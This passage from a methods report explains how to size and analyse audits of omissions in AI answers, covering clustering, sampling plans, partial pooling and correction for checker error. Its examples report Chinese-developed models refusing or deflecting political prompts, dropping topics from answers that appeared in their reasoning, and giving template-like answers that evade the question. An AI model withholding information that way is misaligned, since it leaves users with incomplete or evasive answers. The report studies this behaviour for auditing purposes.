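The two scribe rows have nearly the same correlation but very different design effects. A correlation of 0.08 adds little to the variance with four notes per consultation, but quadruples it with 42 candidate errors per consultation. Adjusting for clustering therefore barely changed the interval for the share of notes with an error, from 27.6–35.3% to 27.0–35.6%, but doubled the width of the interval for the share of candidates. A low correlation doesn't justify ignoring clustering when the clusters are large.

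Żatuchin's correlation is close to the 0.25 in the invented audit, but it is for answers from four models, and answers from a single model probably resemble each other more. Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write three notes for each simulated consultation. The shares of required elements that were correct in all, some or none of the notes imply a correlation of about 0.49 to 0.57 for whether a given element is correct, so three notes gave about as much information as one and a half independent notes. This estimate counts both garbled and missing elements as errors, but most of the errors in that study were omissions.

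The judges' ratings were even more alike. For the least correlated model in the main test, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89, if the same correlation held. Zhang and Martinez simulated a majority vote over ten ratings. When the ratings were independent, the vote classified 99.6% of items correctly, compared with 86.3% for a single rating. When the correlation was 0.90, the vote and the single rating both classified 86.5% correctly. An auditor who pays for ten ratings from the same judge may therefore get almost no more accuracy than from one.

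Accounting for clustering can change a conclusion. In Żatuchin's study, nine English prompts had exact translations into the local language. The models named a person in 66 of 180 answers to the English versions and 28 of 180 answers to the translations. A test that treats the 360 answers as independent gives a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if language had no effect) of about 0.000007. Adjusting for the comparison's design effect of 6.49 raises the p-value to 0.074, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference of 21 percentage points may well be real, but nine pairs of prompts are too few to establish it.

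Żatuchin did not apply this correction everywhere. The published interval for the overall naming rate, 24.1% to 27.6%, treats all 2,400 answers as independent. With the study's own effective sample size of 407, the interval would run from about 22% to 30%.

In other audits, the conclusions still hold. *The Granularity Gap* calculates that its intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow, but every main effect kept its direction with prompts as the unit of analysis.

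Miller found a similar range in standard tests of language models, where several questions share a text. Allowing for this grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, a reading test, 1.10 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which asks each maths question in many languages. These ratios correspond to design effects of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5. The clusters are groups of different questions, so they resemble queries on one topic more than repeated answers to one query.

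### Calculating an interval that allows for clustering

The simplest method is to average within clusters. In the invented audit, the auditor calculates one omission rate for each of the 40 topics and treats the 40 rates as the data. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √40. This also allows for correlation between queries and between the ten items in each answer, without estimating it. Averaging by query would leave out the correlation between queries on the same topic and make the interval too narrow. Averaging works best when the clusters are equal in size, since otherwise a topic with two queries counts as much as one with ten.

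*Cluster-robust standard errors* handle unequal clusters. The auditor starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of answers in the same cluster, based on the product of their deviations from the overall average. If answers in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. Miller recommends this method when test questions come in related groups. The method assumes that clusters are independent of each other but allows any pattern of correlation within them.

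The auditor can also resample whole clusters, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*. The auditor draws 40 topics at random from the 40 in the audit, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers on each, and recalculates the omission rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Fox and colleagues used this method, which suits measures with no simple formula for the standard error, such as a ratio of two omission rates. Resampling single answers would ignore the clustering. Żatuchin found that doing so made the intervals for sources cited in answers about a third too narrow.

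Multilevel models estimate the variation at each level, such as topic, query and answer. They can also adjust for other differences between queries, and their estimates can help plan the next audit. For yes-or-no outcomes, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own probability of failure. The usual alternative, which the paper describes as an approximation, is to put the effective sample size into a formula for independent observations.

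These models need more assumptions, and some fail when a group has no events. One of Żatuchin's measures recorded no named people in 600 answers for Poland, and the standard models gave meaningless results there. Omission audits can have the same problem when a system is good or a kind of omission is rare.

Whichever method auditors use, they should publish the number of omissions for each query. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a safety report on an AI model that was based on five answers to each of 328 prompts but gave only the number of prompts that failed, which was 4. That supports an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail, but readers can't work out the share of answers that were bad. If one bad answer was enough for a prompt to fail, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 answers could have been bad.

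### When there are too few clusters

All these methods become unreliable with few clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the sample. Cluster-robust errors and the cluster bootstrap then tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 clusters. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm have an actual risk of 8% to 12%.

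Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly the cluster bootstrap can fail. (This is not the Qiu who audited DeepSeek-R1.) The two main datasets were SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates and generates many variants of each by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu drew many small tests from each dataset and checked how often a 95% interval contained the score on the full set.

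With 100 maths problems from 50 templates, the cluster bootstrap's intervals contained the true score 97% of the time. This fell to 93% with 20 templates and 85% with 10. For 40 programming tasks, it was 91% with eight projects, 53% with two and 0% with one. With only one project, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width.

One correction is to replace the usual 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution, because the variation was estimated from few clusters. With 40 topics, the multiplier is 2.02, which reduces the 333 effective answers to about 313. With 5 topics, it is 2.78, which halves the effective sample size. Anglin tested this correction in a simulation with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts. Of the intervals based on the effective sample size alone, 93.0% contained the true rate; with the correction, 94.7% did. A *hierarchical bootstrap*,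 which resamples people and then resamples texts within each person, did equally well, although its intervals were too wide when each person had written only about three texts.

The auditor can also estimate the correlation, ρ, from other data. In Qiu's tests, ordinary intervals for 100 problems from 10 templates contained the true score only 54% of the time. Multiplying their width by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other maths questions, raised this to 93%. The method also worked with programming tasks from a single project, where resampling had failed completely.

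The correction did not work for a score called pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened intervals for 10 templates contained the true score only 76% of the time. An omission audit uses a similar measure if it counts a document as missing only when every answer to a query omits it, so a correction designed for average rates may not work there either.

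### Comparing systems on the same queries

Clustering can make a comparison of two systems more precise if both answer the same queries. A hard query then raises both omission rates, and its difficulty largely cancels out when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each query and basing the standard error on those differences. If the two systems' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a fraction r. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 shared queries are as informative as about 286 separate queries for each system.

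Żatuchin compared the models this way. All four answered all 120 prompts, and the share of answers that named a person ranged from 9.3% for Gemini to 38.0% for Grok. To test the difference, Żatuchin shuffled the outcomes among the 20 answers to each prompt 20,000 times, so that each prompt kept its own naming rate. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 shuffles produced a spread as large as the real one. The design effect of 5.90 doesn't apply here because it includes the differences between prompts, which the comparison removes.

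Repeated answers also add more when comparing two systems than when estimating a single rate. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, applies the design-effect formula to the differences between two conditions. ρ then measures how much the difference varies between tasks. If each query is equally hard for both systems, this ρ is zero, and five answers per query from each system count as five independent answers. ρ is higher, and repeats add less, when one system does badly on queries that the other handles well.

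The same experiment gives a formula for the smallest difference it could detect. The formula uses the sum of two values from the t distribution instead of the factor of 2.8 for 80% power. That sum is about 2.9 for 40 topics and about 3.7 for 5.

### Dividing a budget between queries and answers

The best number of answers per query depends on the correlation and on costs. The cost per query includes writing the query and researching its reference list. The cost per answer includes collecting the answer and checking it. For n queries with m answers each, the total cost is n × (cost per query + m × cost per answer), and the variance of the estimated rate is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)/n. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

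m = √((cost per query / cost per answer) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a query costs ten times as much as an answer and ρ is 0.25, this is √(10 × 3), or about 5.5 answers per query. It falls to 3.2 if ρ is 0.5 and to about 1 if ρ is 0.9. If a query costs the same as an answer and ρ is 0.25, it is 1.7.

The next table applies this to a budget of £15,000, with £50 per query, £5 per answer and a ρ of 0.25. It ignores correlation between queries.

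| Answers per query | Queries | Answers | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 272 | 272 |
| 3 | 230 | 690 | 460 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 462 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 348 |

Three or ten answers per query give only about 8% less information than the optimal five, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough. Larger errors lose much more information. For example, the plan with 2,000 answers gives less information than the plan with 690.

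When queries share topics, the same reasoning applies at each level. With the invented audit's correlations, the best number of answers per query rises slightly to about 6. If adding a topic takes five times the resources of adding a query, the best number of queries per topic is about 4.5. Under these assumptions, the plan of five queries per topic with five answers each is sensible.

If the queries already exist, an auditor rarely has a reason to repeat any before using them all. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared ways of using the same number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with ready-made questions. Asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of a plan that used new questions first. Once all the questions had been used, asking them again in different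 words reduced the plan's error further. An auditor who cannot produce more reference lists could also reword existing queries, as long as each rewording asks for the same information.

Many repeats add little in other data too. Didenko and colleagues cite a model in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient (range 0 to 1) only from 0.347 to 0.365.

A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the variation between answers, because this changes the behaviour under test. An item that is missing from 40% of the answers users receive might be present in every answer at temperature zero. Auditors would record no omission for that query, and repeating it would not reveal the mistake.

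### Planning from earlier data

The cost rule needs a value for ρ before the audit begins, which the auditor can estimate from a pilot or earlier audits. Qiu tested how well such estimates predict the precision of a later test.

On GSM-Symbolic, scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so two equally able systems could easily appear to differ by 10 points. In a pilot with templates from 15 other maths questions, the correlation between variants of the same template was 0.74. With that correlation, the simple design effect predicted that using only 10 templates would make the standard deviation 2.77 times as large. On questions outside the pilot, it was 3.52 times as large.

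The simple formula was wrong because it assumes an endless supply of templates. Qiu's plan with one problem per template used between 35% and 75% of the available templates at each difficulty level, so the choice of templates added less variance than the formula assumes. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was 3.49. The same correction matters in an omission audit if the claim is about a fixed list. If a hospital uses only 60 medicines and the audit covers 40 of them, the variance from differences between medicines falls by two thirds. In the invented audit, the 1,000 answers would then be worth about 462 instead of 333.

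On SWE-bench, Qiu used the published results of 10 AI systems to predict the precision of tests on 119 others. The correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04. For 40 tasks from two projects, the predicted standard deviation was 1.27 times that of 40 random tasks, and the measured ratio was typically 1.25. Those 40 tasks were therefore worth about 26 random ones. The results of three earlier systems predicted this nearly as well. The prediction was less accurate for tests drawn from a single project, where the predicted ratio was 1.24 and the measured ratio was 1.16.

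These figures are typical values, and the correlation for individual systems ranged from about 0.007 to 0.073. Qiu advises teams to plan with the earlier estimate and recalculate ρ from their own results. Small pilots can also give inaccurate predictions. With only 6 maths questions, the error in the predicted ratio ranged from −38% to +20%, compared with −11% to +16% for 15 questions. To test how well the estimate carries over to new topics, a pilot has to cover different topics from the audit.

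Qiu's results for MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, show how an auditor can mistake a difference in mix for clustering. Qiu sorted the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, and drew each test's problems from 12 of them. The formula predicted variation of 3.14 times the baseline, fairly close to the measured 2.87. But the extra variation came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels. When every test had the same mix, the ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time, so no correction was necessary.

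The equivalent mistake in an omission audit would be to estimate ρ from a pilot that mixes vaccines, painkillers and cancer drugs, and then run an audit with a fixed number of each. Part of the pilot's correlation would come from differences between these classes, which can't make results vary between audits when the number of each is fixed. The auditor should instead estimate the correlation between answers on the same medicine within each class.

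## What if omissions are concentrated in a few topics?

Suppose a system omits a required item from 80% of its answers on 2% of topics, and from 1% of its answers on all the others. Its average omission rate is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.6%. A system that omits a required item from 2.6% of its answers on every topic would have the same average, but people who ask the first system about one of its high-omission topics will usually get an incomplete answer.

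Refusals, which omit everything on the reference list, are often concentrated in a few topics. In *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek-V3 directly refused 48 of 10,030 prompts (0.48%), and most of those were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Similar refusal rates can also come from different topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The English refusals were more often about freedom of speech and liberalism in China, while the Chinese refusals were more often about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

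### How often a sample misses the affected topics

If 2% of topics are affected, a random sample of 40 topics has a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including none of them. Collecting more answers per topic does not change this probability, so an auditor with a thousand answers on each of the 40 topics would still have a 45% chance of seeing nothing unusual. To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected topic, the auditor needs a sample of 149 topics.

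| Share of topics affected | Chance that 40 random topics include none | Topics needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 299 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 5% | 13% | 59 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 29 |

If an auditor collects 25 answers on each of 40 topics and none of those topics is affected, the auditor would expect about 10 omissions in 1,000 answers. The usual interval would run from 0.4% to 1.6%, which excludes the true average of 2.6%. With one affected topic in the sample, the expected estimate is 3.0%, and with two it is 5.0%.

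The estimate jumps like this because the variance between topics is large. In this example, it is 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.80 − 0.01)², or 0.0122. That is 49% of the total variance of a single answer, so the correlation between answers on the same topic is 0.49. The estimate from 1,000 answers has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the answers were independent.

Allowing for clustering does not protect an auditor who has missed the affected topics. The 40 sampled topics all have rates near 1%, so the estimated correlation is close to zero and the interval stays narrow. Stopping early can also cause an audit to miss these topics. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that ends an evaluation once the interval for the overall score is narrow enough. This rule could end an omission audit before it reaches the first affected topic.

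Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how much results vary between topics. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, announces the methods of Keller and colleagues and gives an example of two reasoning tests on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent when they repeated a question on the test about simple data tables than on the test of logical validity, but their scores varied more between questions. Failures on the table test were therefore concentrated in fewer questions.

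### Conclusions about listed topics and about other topics

NIST separates a system's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the wider population are larger because they also account for which questions were chosen. Two systems can therefore differ reliably on the test even when the data are insufficient to tell which is better across the wider population.

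The same distinction applies to topics. In the invented audit of 1,000 answers with a 20% omission rate, the variance components from the previous section give three different intervals for the same result.

| What the conclusion covers | 95% interval | With unlimited answers to the same queries |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 queries in the audit | 17.9% to 22.1% | no uncertainty |
| Any similar queries on the 40 medicines | 16.7% to 23.3% | 17.5% to 22.5% |
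| Medicines in general | 15.7% to 24.3% | 16.3% to 23.7% |

A common mistake is to calculate a narrow interval that treats the sampled materials as the only ones that exist, then draw conclusions about materials that weren't sampled. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls this the "fixed-effect fallacy", a term from psychology.

Sometimes the listed topics are the whole subject, as with the hospital that uses only 60 medicines. If the system omits warnings about one medicine, an auditor who samples 40 of the 60 at random will leave it out a third of the time. Covering all 60, with fewer answers on each, ensures that it is tested.

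An auditor who chose the topics by hand can draw firm conclusions only about those topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses 12 sensitive topics, including Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward, with 80 questions on each. An auditor can learn a lot from these 960 questions about how a model handles those subjects, but can't use them to calculate a valid margin of error for sensitive topics in general, because the 12 are not a random sample of them.

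### Stratified sampling and oversampling

An auditor who knows where omissions are likely can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the topics into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. To get the overall rate, the auditor multiplies each stratum's rate by its share of the population and adds the results. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same kind of weighted sum to combine human labels with automated ratings whose accuracy differs between domains.

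Auditors can use earlier research to choose strata. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared models on 145 political questions and found that Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, so it makes sense to divide political topics by sensitivity. Language may matter too. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models deflected or heavily qualified 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. An audit that used only English or counted only outright refusals would miss most of these answers.

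Drawing topics from each stratum in proportion to its size helps only a little when the suspect stratum is small. Suppose 5% of topics are suspect, and omissions affect 30% of those and about 0.5% of the rest, or about 2% of all topics. A proportional sample of 40 topics would include only two suspect ones. *Oversampling* means drawing more topics from a stratum than its share of the population, then weighting each stratum's results by its true share.

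| Suspect topics | Other topics | Chance of including no affected topic | Standard error of the estimated share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on average (simple random sample) | 38 on average | 45% | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 38 | 40% | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 30 | 2.4% | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 20 | 0.07% | 1.6 points |
| 40 | 0 | almost zero | no estimate for the whole population |

These figures assume that the auditor always recognises an affected topic. The plan with 10 suspect topics gives the most precise overall estimate because it follows the standard rule of sampling each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Sampling 20 suspect topics makes the overall estimate slightly less precise but gives the auditor better information about the suspect topics.

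The weights are essential. If the auditor finds 6 affected topics among 20 suspect ones and none among 20 others, the raw share is 6 in 40, or 15%. The weighted share is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0%, or 1.5%, so publishing the raw share as the system's general rate would overstate the problem tenfold. But the weighted share is also uncertain, because 20 ordinary topics are too few to show that almost none of the other 95% are affected.

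Oversampling also depends on the auditor's suspicions. An automated crawler, such as the one in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, can look for refused topics without a preset list, and the auditor can add any it finds to the suspect stratum. The share of refusals among those topics doesn't estimate the system's refusal rate, because the crawler selects topics that the system refuses. To estimate a rate, the auditor has to define the strata first, then draw topics at random within them and collect new answers.

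### Estimates that borrow from other topics

An auditor who wants a separate omission rate for each topic often has only a few answers per topic. If a system omits an item from four of five answers on one topic, the raw rate is 80%, but five answers are weak evidence. The auditor could instead report the overall average, but that ignores differences between topics. *Partial pooling* combines the topic's rate with the overall average, giving the topic's rate more weight when it is based on more answers.

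Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, give a formula for this. If the topic's raw rate has a sampling variance of s² and the true rates of topics have a variance of A around their predicted values, the estimate is

(A/(A + s²)) × raw rate + (s²/(A + s²)) × predicted rate

The predicted rate can be the overall average or a model's prediction from the topic's features. In the example with 2% of topics affected, the average is 2.6% and A is 0.0122. If a topic has four omissions in five answers, s² is 0.8 × 0.2/5, or 0.032, so the topic's own data get a weight of 28% and its estimated omission rate is 24%. If it has 20 omissions in 25 answers, the raw rate is also 80%, but the weight rises to 66% and the estimate to 53%.

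Like the simple confidence interval, this way of calculating s² fails when there are no omissions. A topic with none in five answers would keep its raw rate of 0% instead of being pulled towards the average. A multilevel model for yes-or-no outcomes avoids this problem. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends such models particularly when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. Its models can also handle topics with different numbers of answers.

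Fogliato and colleagues tested partial pooling by repeatedly drawing small samples from large sets of questions and comparing the estimates with the scores on the full sets. On multiple-choice tests, partial pooling's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the raw averages, and its confidence intervals were 20% narrower. With 10 questions per topic, the median reduction in error was 19%, and with 50 it was 14%. But on BIG-bench, a set of text-generation tasks, its error was 1.6 times that of the raw averages.

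A topic with no data gets the predicted rate, so an untested topic in the example would get an estimate of 2.6%, although its true rate is either 1% or 80%. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), even when a population is well estimated, estimates for members with little data remain uncertain.

### Can partial pooling hide a real outlier?

One objection is that an auditor looking for a few badly affected topics should not use a method that makes unusual topics look ordinary. Statisticians have argued about the same problem in hospital ratings. Hospital Compare, a website of the US health insurance programme Medicare, published death rates after heart attacks. Its model pulled small hospitals' rates towards the national average of about 15%. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015)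 ask whether the resulting near-average rates are "a discovery or an assumption".

They conclude that it was a mistake. No single small hospital had enough patients to show that the model was wrong, but small hospitals as a group clearly had higher death rates than average. *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) had already found that the model understated the poor results of hospitals with few patients.

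The remedy in both papers is to improve the prediction that small units are pulled towards. George and colleagues added each hospital's number of patients, staffing and ability to perform heart procedures to the model. They fitted it to two years of data and checked whether its predictions matched the results of groups of hospitals in the next six months. *Improving the Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Medicare expert panel also recommended considering such predictions, so that small hospitals with poor results would not appear average.

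An omission auditor can do the same with strata. If the topic with four omissions in five answers belongs to a class with an average rate of 40%, and A is unchanged, the estimate rises from 24% to 51%. The auditor can then add up the estimates for each class and compare them with a new sample.

This doesn't help with a single outlier topic in an otherwise ordinary class. The problem there is often the assumed distribution of omission rates across topics. The formula suits rates that spread smoothly around a centre, but the example has two separate types of topic. Under a model that included both types, with the correct omission rate and share of topics for each, four omissions in five answers would make it almost certain that the topic was affected, and its estimated rate would be 80%. A real auditor would have to estimate those rates and shares from the data, which is difficult with only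 one or two affected topics in the sample.

Intervals from partial pooling need care for the same reason. Fogliato and colleagues warn that their intervals guarantee 95% coverage on average across all topics, not for each topic. If 2% of topics are outliers, the intervals could miss the true rate for every outlier and still reach 95% on average. Fogliato and colleagues also advise against the method for analysts who care about only some of the topics.

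Without pooling, though, many apparent outliers are false. *Quality of Quality Measurement* (Glance, Li and Dick, 2016) used simulated hospitals whose true quality was known. According to OR Manager (2016), a trade publication, pooling missed 90.6% of the low-quality hospitals when patient numbers were low, compared with 65.3% without pooling. But 38.9% of the hospitals labelled low-quality without pooling were actually average, compared with 5.3% with pooling.

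Which mistake is worse depends on how the result is used. Wrongly labeling a hospital can lose it money and patients, while wrongly flagging a topic in an omission audit only means collecting more answers. An auditor can therefore use raw rates to choose topics for follow-up and pooled rates for the published table. The follow-up should use new queries and exclude the answers that first raised suspicion. If answers were independent, an ordinary topic with a 1% omission rate would produce two or more omissions in 20 new answers less than 2% of the time.

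### The 2025 audit of DeepSeek-R1

Qiu and colleagues' audit of DeepSeek-R1 shows how these problems arise in real data. They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a news organisation that preserves articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 baseline topics unrelated to China, such as the Suez Canal blockage and global warming. They ran the prompts in February and March 2025, so the results describe only the version DeepSeek offered then.

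For each prompt, Qiu and colleagues counted how many of the topic's keywords appeared in the model's reasoning and how many in its final answer. The relevance score is the number in the answer divided by the number in the reasoning, times 100. The score was zero for 72 prompts, meaning that at least one keyword appeared in the reasoning but none in the answer. That is 11.1% of all 646 prompts, or 11.4% excluding the 12 that produced neither reasoning nor an answer.

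A score of zero is a crude sign of omission. An answer can score zero and still discuss the topic in other words, or avoid a zero by repeating the topic's name while leaving out everything important about it. Published results for one answer per prompt also can't show whether the same 72 topics always lose their keywords or a larger number lose them only sometimes.

The 646 topics are subjects that Chinese authorities had already censored, so they are effectively a suspect stratum. If they were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval for the rate would be about 8.7% to 13.6%. Applying the rate to Chinese politics in general would require data on other political topics and a weight for each kind of topic.

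Qiu and colleagues sorted the topics into 12 groups of between 15 and 103 prompts. Legal institutions, politics and history had the highest rates of missing answers or answers without keywords. The rate for history was about a quarter of 19 prompts. Five cases in 19 would give an exact 95% interval of about 9% to 51%, so the group's true rate could be below the overall rate. The simple normal approximation would give 7% to 46%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

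### Groups with no cases

The baseline and two of the 12 groups had no cases. As the highest rate compatible with this result, the auditor can use the rate at which zero cases would occur only 5% of the time. With 20 prompts, that rate is 13.9%, because 0.861^20 is about 0.05.

| Group | Prompts | Upper bound on the true rate (one-sided 95%) | Chance of zero cases if the true rate were 11.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
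| Baseline | 20 | 13.9% | 9.5% |
| Environment and rural issues | 15 | 18.1% | 17% |
| Technology and science | 22 | 12.7% | 7.5% |

None of the three results rules out a rate of 11.1%. The count alone therefore doesn't establish that the baseline differs from the sensitive prompts, or support the claim by Qiu and colleagues that the two groups "appear non-sensitive to DeepSeek". If every group had a rate of 11.1%, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one of the 12 had no cases, but only about a 5% chance that two or more had none. At that rate, a group would need 26 prompts for a 95% chance of at least one case.

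Partial pooling would raise both estimates above zero. If the overall rate counted as much as 30 extra prompts in each group, the estimates would be 7.4% for environment and rural issues and 6.4% for technology and science.

### Tests that use the whole score

Counting only zero scores treats an answer that keeps one keyword in ten the same as one that keeps all ten. Qiu and colleagues therefore also compared the full relevance scores using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. They tested general issues and specific events separately, each against 10 baseline topics. The sensitive prompts scored lower in both cases (p = 0.029 for general issues and p = 0.001 for specific events).

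These tests are much better evidence of a difference than the zero count, but they don't show that sensitivity caused it. The baseline topics were well-known subjects from outside China, and their prompts left out the words "in China". Ordinary, uncensored Chinese topics, prompted with the same wording, would have made a closer comparison.

Qiu and colleagues also compared each of R1's answers with an expected answer, which they produced by giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 as a prompt. They scored the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1, based on shared words. Similarity was significantly lower than in the baseline for three groups: COVID-19 and public health, social issues and rights, and environment and rural issues. The environment and rural issues group is the one with 15 prompts and no cases, so its zero count did not mean that R1 treated it like the baseline. The p-values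 would need a correction for testing 12 groups, and lower similarity may reflect different wording as well as missing content.

High similarity doesn't prove that an answer is complete either. No history answer scored below 0.40, even though that group had one of the highest rates of missing answers and keywords. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself may have drifted from the prompt, in which case V3 would have produced an equally irrelevant expected answer. V3 may also leave out the same facts as R1, and the comparison would not reveal this. *R1dacted* tested V3 on prompts chosen because they tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 responded to 12.9% of them with template-like replies that expressed positive sentiment about China and failed to answer the question accurately.

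## What happens when the checker misses omissions or invents them?

The *checker* that decides whether each answer contains an omission may be a person, a program or an AI model. Real checkers miss some omissions and report others that don't exist, and the calculations so far mostly leave out these errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of answers with an omission that the checker flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of complete answers that it wrongly flags. An auditor can also measure both per item, as long as the omission rate is also per item.

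### Correcting the apparent rate

The *apparent rate* is the share of answers that the checker flags. It combines real omissions with false alarms:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the true omission rate is 5%, it flags 8.75% of answers. If the true rate is 50%, it flags 42.5%. At a true rate of 20%, missed omissions and false alarms cancel out, and it flags 20%. The checker therefore overstates omission rates below 20% and understates rates above it.

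An auditor who knows the sensitivity and false-alarm rate can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With an apparent rate of 8.75%, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 5%. The denominator, *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags complete and incomplete answers equally often. The correction works only if J is above zero, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists among its assumptions.

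The corrected rate is unstable when J is small, because the formula divides any error in the apparent rate by J. An error of 1 percentage point becomes 1.3 points if J is 0.75 but 10 points if J is 0.1. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J².

The correction is also unreliable when the apparent rate is close to the false-alarm rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether comments from different reviewers were similar. In a test set with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The study sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate is below this false-alarm rate. But with only 3 errors in 94, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so an apparent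 rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 4.5% or of zero. To allow for this, each round of the study's bootstrap redraws the sensitivity and false-alarm rate as well as the papers.

If a checker flags nothing, the formula can't correct for what it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no defects in a batch of AI agents' conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. The corrected rate is zero even if the judge raises no false alarms. In earlier tests, the judge had found about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If it had caught each of the 23 defects independently with that probability, it would have had only a 0.6% chance of missing them all, so it probably did worse on this batch or the defects were very similar.

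### Why checker error requires more answers

When a checker has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate in two groups, the false alarms cancel out of the comparison, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J (sensitivity minus false-alarm rate). If a system omits something from 20% of answers in one group and 10% in the other, a checker with a J of 0.75 measures a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The auditor can divide by J to recover the true gap of 10 points, but this also enlarges the standard error, so the comparison gains no power.

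The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the sample needed to detect the smaller gap grows roughly with 1/J². A checker with a J of 0.75 requires about 1.8 times as many answers as a perfect checker, one with a J of 0.5 about 4 times as many, and one with a J of 0.2 about 25 times as many.

### How well AI judges find omissions

Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on a benchmark of clinical notes released in August 2026. It has 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one planted error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202.

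To make the complete notes, a model listed the facts in each consultation's transcript without seeing the note. Other models reviewed the list, and the team used it to repair a clinician's note. In a test on consultations with human-written fact lists, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts. Removing a fact was harder, because notes repeat facts. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the checks. The benchmark therefore also includes notes in which a fragment or full restatement of the removed fact survives elsewhere.

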